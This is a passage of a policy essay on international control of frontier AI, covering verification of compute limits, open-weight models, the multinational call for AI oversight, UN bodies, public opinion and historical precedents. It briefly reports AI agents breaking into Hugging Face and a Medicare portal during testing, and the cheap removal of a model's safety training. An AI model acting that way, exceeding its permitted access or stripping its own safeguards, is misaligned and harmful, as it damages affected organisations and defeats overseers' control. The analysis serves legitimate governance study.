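Changes in how developers train models make checking harder. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. The chips generating those attempts do much the same work as chips answering customers' questions, so an inspector cannot easily tell whether they are being used for training or for customers. Developers have also learnt to spread training over several sites with slower connections between them, so a large training run no longer needs one large building.

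A very low limit would deal with some of these problems but would be very intrusive. Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the rate above, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach the limit, so a group with an unmonitored cluster could not break it quickly. But inspectors would have to register equipment in universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this agreement does not exist.

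The military promise from Shenzhen is harder to verify than any of these limits. A drone that waits for a human's approval may contain the same chips as one that does not, and a software change could remove the requirement in minutes. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In peacetime, inspectors could at most watch exercises and read procedures, and armies do not have to follow those procedures in a war.

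### Models that anyone can download

Even a well-verified agreement between Washington and Beijing would not control models already on other people's computers. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can copy a model and run it without permission. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, but American companies publish them too. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

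Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model, and falls below even the strict monitoring threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues. The server's owner can also remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

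In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Trump claims the American lead is at least a year. Benchmarks may understate the gaps, since developers can tune models to well-known tests, and both estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and its current rivals, so the gaps may have widened. Even a one-year lag would be short compared with the time governments usually need to negotiate an inspection system.

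A limit on building powerful models would therefore need a separate and probably lower limit on publishing them. Otherwise Chinese and American developers could keep to the agreement and still release models at the permitted maximum, which a criminal group or a third country could then improve. But a publication limit would restrict the open models that researchers use to study safety and that countries without a frontier developer use to avoid depending on one. China would give up more than the United States, since its companies rely more on open release to win users abroad. A compromise might let developers publish a model once outsiders had tested it and found no severe danger, but the two countries would have to agree on the tests.

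The incident channel has the same gap. Bessent described it as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. If criminals in a third country run a Chinese open model that attacks an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about it, and the model's developer, such as DeepSeek, cannot switch off their copy.

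## The call by more than twenty governments for control of frontier AI, and the United Nations

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, although a runaway agent could harm their citizens too. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal for international oversight of frontier AI. Støre had given his reasons the week before in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

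Reports disagree about how many countries signed because the list grew. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Two of the 22 were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, nine more joined soon afterwards. That brings the total to about 30. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the first list.

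### The three requests

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders first ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. But testing is mandatory only if someone other than the company requires it, and the leaders do not promise to pass laws that would do so.

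The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. The leaders justify their appeal partly by citing AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers. A rule about testing before deployment would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Stopping it would also have required a rule on how developers contain a model while they train and test it.

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access for every region to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Their call does not define a serious incident. Under California's definition, the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not count, although Australia's prime minister signed the call.

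Finally, they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Before the institution could convene states on this basis, experts would have to name a dangerous capability and agree on a test for it, and evaluators would have to report that a model had passed the test. The proposal is incomplete as an if-then commitment because the leaders name no capability, numerical threshold, test or evaluator, and do not say what governments should do once they have met.

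Hindustan Times (2026) adds that the call is not binding and creates no agency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it also does not explicitly request slower development. This vagueness probably made the call easier to sign. Governments as different as those of Canada, Kazakhstan and South Africa agreed to it within two weeks of the warnings from Anthropic's staff that helped prompt it, and they could hardly have negotiated a threshold in that time.

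### Power without a frontier developer

Hardly any of the signatories have a frontier developer on their territory. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity, and investors willing to lose billions, and few places outside the United States and China have all of these. European leaders discussed the problem in Dublin on 13 November. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) describes their briefing note, which lists dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software.

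These governments still have some power over frontier AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. A few firms decide what to build and when to release it, but they need customers, equipment and sites, many of which are in other countries.

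Access to customers is the most practical of these to use. Eight of the original signatories belong to the EU, which already requires companies to comply with the AI Act to sell in its market. The other signatories could copy the Act's requirements instead of writing their own.

The Netherlands has a different kind of power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in principle refuse to export these machines to countries that reject AI inspections, but this would be a clumsy way to pressure them. Chipmakers use the same machines to make chips for phones and ordinary computers, and machines already delivered would keep running for years. ASML also relies on American components, so the US government could retaliate.

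Data centres offer more precise control, since a government can attach conditions to a building permit or a grid connection. According to ETN's *Stubb uskoo Suomen nousevan tekoälyinfran suurvallaksi* (2026), Stubb told a technology conference in November that Finland has about 50 data centres and about 150 more in planning. But he was praising Finland as a place to build them, and mentioned that Google plans to invest €13 billion there. If Finland alone demanded inspections, Google could build in Sweden. Inspections would be harder to avoid if all the governments competing for such investment demanded them together.

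The EU is in a similar position. It plans seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and is raising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. A government that wants its own frontier developer has less reason to support a limit that would stop that developer from catching up, although a high limit would not affect the developer for some time.

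Talent and legitimacy are softer forms of influence. Canada has trained and employed some of the field's best-known researchers, and several signatories have institutes that could evaluate models, but they cannot stop their experts from taking jobs in San Francisco. On legitimacy, Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states took part in none. The signatures of Kenya, Moldova and Bahrain, which are outside the G7, make it harder to dismiss the appeal as a rich countries' project or as something that leading companies devised to protect themselves.

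### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The September call revived an aim that governments had stated at the first AI summits and then neglected.

| Summit | Who agreed | Place of safety in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | The main subject, with a focus on catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU on the leaders' declaration, 27 and the EU on the ministers' statement | One of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusion |
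| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | One topic among several, including access, jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | A condition for trust and wider use, in a programme mainly about development |

At Bletchley Park, "safety" mostly meant preventing disasters such as loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted biological attack. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test models for such dangers. In Seoul, ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

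The ministers' thresholds never appeared. France renamed the 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its scope. Norway, for example, joined a French initiative on AI's environmental impact, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025). Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the event was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

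The American and British governments refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice President Vance objected to excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Within months both governments had renamed their safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and hostile states, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

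India then called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Many developing countries were most concerned with whether they would have any significant AI to regulate, so the hosts emphasised skills, computing power and public services. This was a reasonable correction to an agenda that a few rich countries had set. But the final declaration was voluntary and contained few demands on frontier developers, which helps to explain why so many governments could endorse it.

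"Safety" thus came to cover reliability, fairness, cybersecurity and public trust as well as the prevention of disasters. A government can sincerely support safety in one of these senses while opposing limits on frontier models. The governments that issued the September call avoided some of the confusion by asking for "control" and citing actual break-ins. They also returned to the idea of thresholds, 28 months after Seoul, but still did not propose any.

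### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI, both limited to civilian uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

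The panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the United Nations. It presented its first assessment in July, when representatives of 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that the scientists and the diplomats still work separately. They want a formal way for the panel's findings to reach negotiators before the next meeting in May 2027, and they propose a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part.

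Their most substantial proposal is a common baseline for safety, which the UN would assemble from documents such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and existing technical standards. This would be much quicker than starting from scratch. But the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. The UN would have to settle the points on which the original negotiators could not agree, or the baseline would be as vague as its sources.

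### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September the Security Council heard from company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Council is the only UN body that can order every member state to act, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such an order. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the United States rejects any centralised international control of AI. The Council cannot impose limits on frontier models as long as that is American policy.

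Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." This is a fair warning against hasty rules and a good argument for an international scientific panel, which his government opposed.

A former chief of staff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, complains in IPS Journal about the narrow range of speakers. The executives who warned the Council about AI were building it, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, was the only invited speaker from outside the industry. No women spoke, and apart from member states' representatives, neither did anyone from civil society or the Global South. Inviting the panel's other co-chair, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, would have partly remedied this. The companies could describe the dangers of their own models with authority, but their stake in how governments define the problem made them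 poor judges of how much outside control those models needed.

The same article criticises the Council for ignoring AI's effects on jobs, inequality and mental health. But the Council's mandate is peace and security, and many members said they did not want to intrude on other UN agencies, so nobody was in charge of the whole subject.

### An atomic agency for AI

Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The checks resemble bookkeeping. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure samples, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. For each plant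 they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 507 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it tries to detect the loss of that amount before anyone could turn it into a bomb.

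The equation works because plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer there. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner's stock would look complete even if ten other countries had the model. Inspectors could apply the equation to chips, which cannot be in two places at once.

The amount of computation that matters also changes, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2031 as it is now. If the computation needed for a given AI capability continues to halve every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 2^(60/8), or about 180, in five years. Inspectors who could detect a dangerous training run today would then have to detect runs about 180 times smaller.

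Even the IAEA can miss what a state does not declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. The agency later gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those powers.

The September call also faces political difficulties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers volunteer only some civilian sites. An AI agency with the same arrangement would inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly and leave out most American and Chinese laboratories, which are the ones the signatories mainly need inspected. The signatories also have less to offer in return for inspections. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with reactors,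 but the signatories do not own the frontier models that others might want in exchange.

Chesterman doubts that governments will build anything ambitious without a crisis, noting that the IAEA was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, and recalls that when the UN discussed such institutions in 2024, there was little interest and even less funding. Even the IAEA, which both superpowers eventually agreed to, was created more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

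IPS Journal describes two more hopeful precedents. Governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock, and in 1989 they created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. Both began as small groups of broadly like-minded countries, which is largely why they were quick. The task force's recommendations are soft law, but it names countries that fall short, and foreign banks then become wary of doing business with those countries. About 30 governments could start a similar body for AI without American or Chinese consent, though its influence over developers would depend on how much they needed those governments' markets.

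The article also proposes a voting rule from the OECD's work on bribery, under which a country cannot block a critical assessment of itself. This would be useful in a body that included the countries where frontier developers are based, if those countries agreed to it. Staffing the body would be harder, because banking supervisors from different countries cooperate well by doing much the same job, and few governments have an official with comparable authority over AI. The European AI Office, which can investigate and impose fines, is an exception.

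### China's proposals

China has its own plans for global AI governance. In October 2023 President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control, testing according to risk, and a stronger voice for developing countries under the UN. It also stresses national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies against other countries, an evident reference to American export controls. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

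These proposals overlap considerably with the September call. Both sets of governments want human control, a role for the UN and wider access to the technology. They differ most on verification. The European leaders want an institution that can enable checks, whereas the Chinese plans focus on development and cooperation and do not offer to open Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors. Beijing may also prefer a body it helped design to one that Finland and Norway proposed. It has given no public reason for not joining the September call, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

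The Chinese offer can be more attractive than a treaty on capability thresholds to a government with no AI industry and little computing power. Critics in Washington see the offer as a bid for influence, which it surely is in part. A rival offer would still need to include training, equipment or access to models as well as rules. The September call recognises this need but allocates no money to it.

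American and Chinese objections to a new institution therefore differ. The Trump administration opposes central control as such. China supports UN governance in principle, and might accept an institution that respected sovereignty and had weak inspection powers. Such a body could set standards and hold meetings, but it could not reassure a government that suspected its rival of cheating.

### What the signatories have done since

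France, which had not signed at the launch, organised a separate declaration in November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that malfunction. Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

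Britain joined the Paris discussion and wants to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so an agreement there would cover the main countries missing from the September list. But the G20 usually decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the text.

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch considers all this a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could already enforce their own laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that governments need not wait for a treaty, but neither the hacking laws nor the EU's rules clearly cover what OpenAI's agents did. Stricter enforcement would also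 do little for Kenya or Singapore, whose laws have much less power over American developers.

At a video meeting in October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the signatories' most practical idea so far, a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures, including near misses, much as the aviation industry does. The scheme needs no capability threshold or new treaty. With a standard contact in each government, OpenAI would not have had to send its Medicare warning to a public tip-off address. But developers hold most of the evidence, so participating governments would still have to persuade or compel them to report.

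## What publics want from AI rules, and how they are consulted

Governments, executives and company employees wrote the proposals described so far. Most other people have had a say only through elections and opinion polls. In nearly every country where pollsters have asked, a majority wants AI regulated, but people differ widely in how much they trust governments and companies to do it. A few organisers have also asked groups of citizens to propose rules.

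### Why an agreement needs public consent

A new government can undo what the last one agreed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The November 2026 election pushed policy the other way, towards a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force. Neither the 2024 election nor the 2026 one was a referendum on AI, so a rule that only one party supports can disappear for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

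Users can also evade rules they see no point in. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and more than half avoided revealing when they had used it. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards just as privately, and the consequences could be much more serious than those of breaking an office policy.

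The moral reason to consult the public is that the people who bear the risks did not choose them. Unlike a patient who agrees to a risky operation for her own benefit, someone in Nairobi cannot refuse the risk that a model built in San Francisco will help a stranger release a virus. Most of the profit from that model also goes to other people.

People can consent to a system of rules without approving each one. Airline passengers never voted on how regulators certify aircraft, and few could describe the process. They accept it because flying is very safe and because governments they elect could change it. Frontier AI has no comparable safety record, and most people in the world cannot vote in American elections or change the government in Beijing.

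### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in late June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned and 37 per cent felt both equally. The rise may be chance, because the 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points and the difference between two surveys of that precision has a margin of about 2.5. Pew finished the survey about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that incident.

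In February, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to distrust the government's ability to regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Trump replaced Biden during that period, so many people were probably judging the president rather than the rules. A regulator with some independence from the White House might keep its support longer when the presidency changes hands.

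People in other countries also want rules. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI regulation necessary, including a majority in every country except India, where 48 per cent did. International law was the most popular form of regulation, with support from 76 per cent overall and at least 60 per cent in each country. Eighty-four per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a person could correct or override it. Independent third-party assurance, which many policy experts emphasise, ranked last of the eight safeguards, though 74 per cent still said it would help.

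There is less evidence on whether the public wants AI models to be tested before release. In a Gallup survey of American adults in spring 2025, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI, and 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. However, people who want tests may not want to keep a model off the market until it passes them.

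People disagree much more about whether they are already safe and whom to trust. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Gillespie and colleagues. The last comes from a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, as reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The reproduction has no figure for China or Nigeria.

| Country | Current laws and safeguards are adequate | Benefits of AI outweigh the risks | Trust own government to regulate AI |
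|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 35% | 31% |
| Brazil | 54% | 44% | 48% |
| South Africa | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| India | 73% | 55% | 65% |
| China | 69% | 69% | No figure |
| Nigeria | 70% | 74% | No figure |

More than 90 per cent of respondents in China, India and Nigeria had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the United States and several other rich countries, 60 per cent or fewer did. Expectations about work also differ. Stanford HAI reports that 67 per cent of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60 per cent of people in India, Nigeria and Mexico expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

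The Chinese answers need some caution, because people may hesitate to criticise their government or its favoured industries to a pollster. A separate United Nations survey also found high trust among Chinese respondents, at 83 per cent, according to The Star's *Study* (2025), but the same doubt applies. People in poorer countries may be optimistic simply because they have more to gain. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve their education, according to the South African technology site Stuff.

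Publics also distrust the two governments whose agreement matters most. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on surveys of Americans and of 28,333 adults in other countries, the latter interviewed by phone or in person. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most frontier developers and still look to everyone else like a deal between two powers they distrust. Much of this distrust reflects people's opinions of the countries themselves. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view (Pew Research Center, 2025).

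### What a survey answer leaves open

In the 47-country survey, only 17 per cent of respondents knew of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43 per cent considered the existing protections adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was in that 43 per cent, about 26 per cent of all respondents considered the protections adequate without knowing of any.

The wording of a question changes the answer. When a pollster asks only about regulation, 70 per cent call it necessary. But when Ipsos and Google made people choose, 58 per cent preferred advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41 per cent preferred protecting affected industries through regulation, according to Stanford HAI. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second question is about protecting industries, not preventing disasters, but a politician could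 cite either as what the public wants.

Online samples are also younger, more urban and better educated than the population of a country such as Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54 per cent of people with high incomes thought regulation necessary, compared with at least 72 per cent of everyone else. Their sample may therefore understate demand for rules in some poorer countries, although they say the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

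Agreeing with a statement in a poll also doesn't show what someone would give up for it. A person who favours human control may be imagining a bank clerk who can reverse a loan decision. She has not said whether she would accept a worse model or a longer wait for a cure in exchange for safety, or which warnings should make a developer stop training. She may also base her vote on food prices instead. AI is at least gaining importance as a public concern. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll in rich and developing countries in which AI ranked above immigration and energy security as a concern.

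### Asking citizens to write the rules

In a citizens' assembly or jury, organisers choose a small group that resembles the population and give its members time to learn and discuss before they make recommendations. IPPOSI, an Irish group that brings together patients' organisations, scientists and industry, convened 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and wanted AI to always work alongside humans. Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland discussed AI in general in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

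Neither group could make anyone act. In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ reported. It was still calling for one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

What happened after a 2023 experiment is easier to trace because an AI developer helped organise it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. They recruited a sample broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened for some familiarity with AI. Participants read a short introduction and some example rules, then used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own but cannot reply to each other. They contributed 1,127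 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

Polis, which groups people who vote alike, found two groups that agreed on most statements. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, kept rules that both groups supported, and rewrote them as instructions for a model. They left out statements that ranked individual liberty against collective welfare because the groups disagreed on them. About half of the ideas in the public's version matched the "constitution", or list of principles, that Anthropic already used in training. The public's version put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

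Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues found in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the public's model showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. It has since replaced that constitution with a much longer one, written mainly by its own staff.

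The experiment showed that ordinary people can write rules that a developer can use. It was less deliberative than a jury, because participants heard no experts and could not argue with each other. Anthropic also chose the question and decided which results to adopt. It asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one. A law could at least require a developer or regulator that consults the public to publish why it rejected a recommendation.

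The British group Connected by Data has suggested ways to do this internationally. One is for citizens to review AI summits and scientific reports, according to The Living Library. Drawing these citizens from all regions could give a voice to people whose governments have little influence at the UN.

### Moral arguments from outside industry and government

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers.

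The date connects AI with an older argument about consent. Many employers in 1891 held that a wage was fair if the worker had agreed to it. Leo XIII replied that a worker who accepts harsh terms because he has no better choice is a victim of force and injustice. By the same reasoning, a company could not justify a dangerous or degrading use of AI merely because people had clicked "accept" or an employee had agreed to it to keep her job.

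The Vatican had already applied this tradition to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note by two of its departments. They argued that only humans can be morally responsible, so the people who design and use a system must answer for its effects. They also objected to the concentration of power over AI in a few companies and repeated Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

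In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi reached some similar conclusions from ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that a person becomes fully a person through relationships with others. Mhlambi criticised AI developers for excluding marginalised communities from the design of systems that affect them, and for concentrating wealth and power. On this view, developers wrong the people a system affects by leaving them out of its design, even if the system works well.

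The two traditions treat consent differently. In Catholic teaching, every person has a dignity that no majority can take away, so some uses of AI would be wrong even if most people approved. Ubuntu emphasizes participation more, though critics worry that it can subordinate individuals to the community. Both traditions give reasons for restraint that don't depend on profit or on who is winning the AI race, although neither provides a number for a capability threshold. Those reasons may reach people who would ignore a company's safety framework.

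### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The obvious objection to consulting the public is that most people know too little about AI to set technical limits. Stanford HAI describes a comparison in which the public's forecasts of AI capabilities matched experts' forecasts only 9 per cent of the time. When the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. People who underestimate how quickly AI will improve could set limits too late.

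A common reply is that the public can decide how much risk is acceptable while experts work out how to stay within it. The Netherlands does this with floods. Dutch law sets a basic standard that a person living behind a dike should have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Engineers then calculate how high and strong each dike must be. Citizens can have a view on the acceptable risk without understanding hydraulics.

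For AI, suppose that a parliament accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a catastrophe caused by frontier models. If developers released 20 such models a year and shared the risk equally, each could add at most 1 in 200,000. Testers would then have to show that a model met this limit. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 200,000 trials would take about 600,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run that many realistic trials of whether a model would help a terrorist, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and a good theory of how dikes fail, but AI researchers have no comparable records or theory. Even if the public chose an acceptable level of risk, experts could not say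 whether a model met it.

Citizens could still decide what happens when the experts don't know. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model needed stricter safeguards in May 2025, it applied them, but another company might not have. The law could require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or a regulator to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. The choice depends mainly on whether people would rather risk blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. A citizens' jury could make that choice without knowing how to train a model, provided that someone honestly explained what the consequences of each mistake might be.

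## Three older cases: biological weapons, nuclear power and state conduct in cyberspace

In three earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies, governments and industries mixed law and norms in very different proportions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty without inspectors. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators created a private body to inspect their plants, while a federal regulator kept the power to close them. UN members have agreed on 11 norms for state conduct in cyberspace that no court can enforce.

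Such comparisons can easily mislead. Chesterman quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's complaint that responses to new technology often rest on "shallow analogies". People also tend to choose precedents that suit their proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for stopping large training runs and draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, both of which provide for inspections. Anyone who started from biological weapons would probably be more pessimistic. Three cases are too few to show how often a method would work, but even one success can show that it is possible and what it depended on.

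### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate with them. Members of the 1972 convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The convention lists no microbes and sets no amounts, so it covers a germ engineered next year as well as the anthrax of 1972. This wording has lasted half a century, while a compute threshold can become obsolete in a few years. The drawback is that a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may grow the same culture and differ only in purpose.

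Rosenberg points out in *Allergic Reaction* that the convention contained no measures for verification or compliance. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made civilian medicines. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant, and they learnt the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

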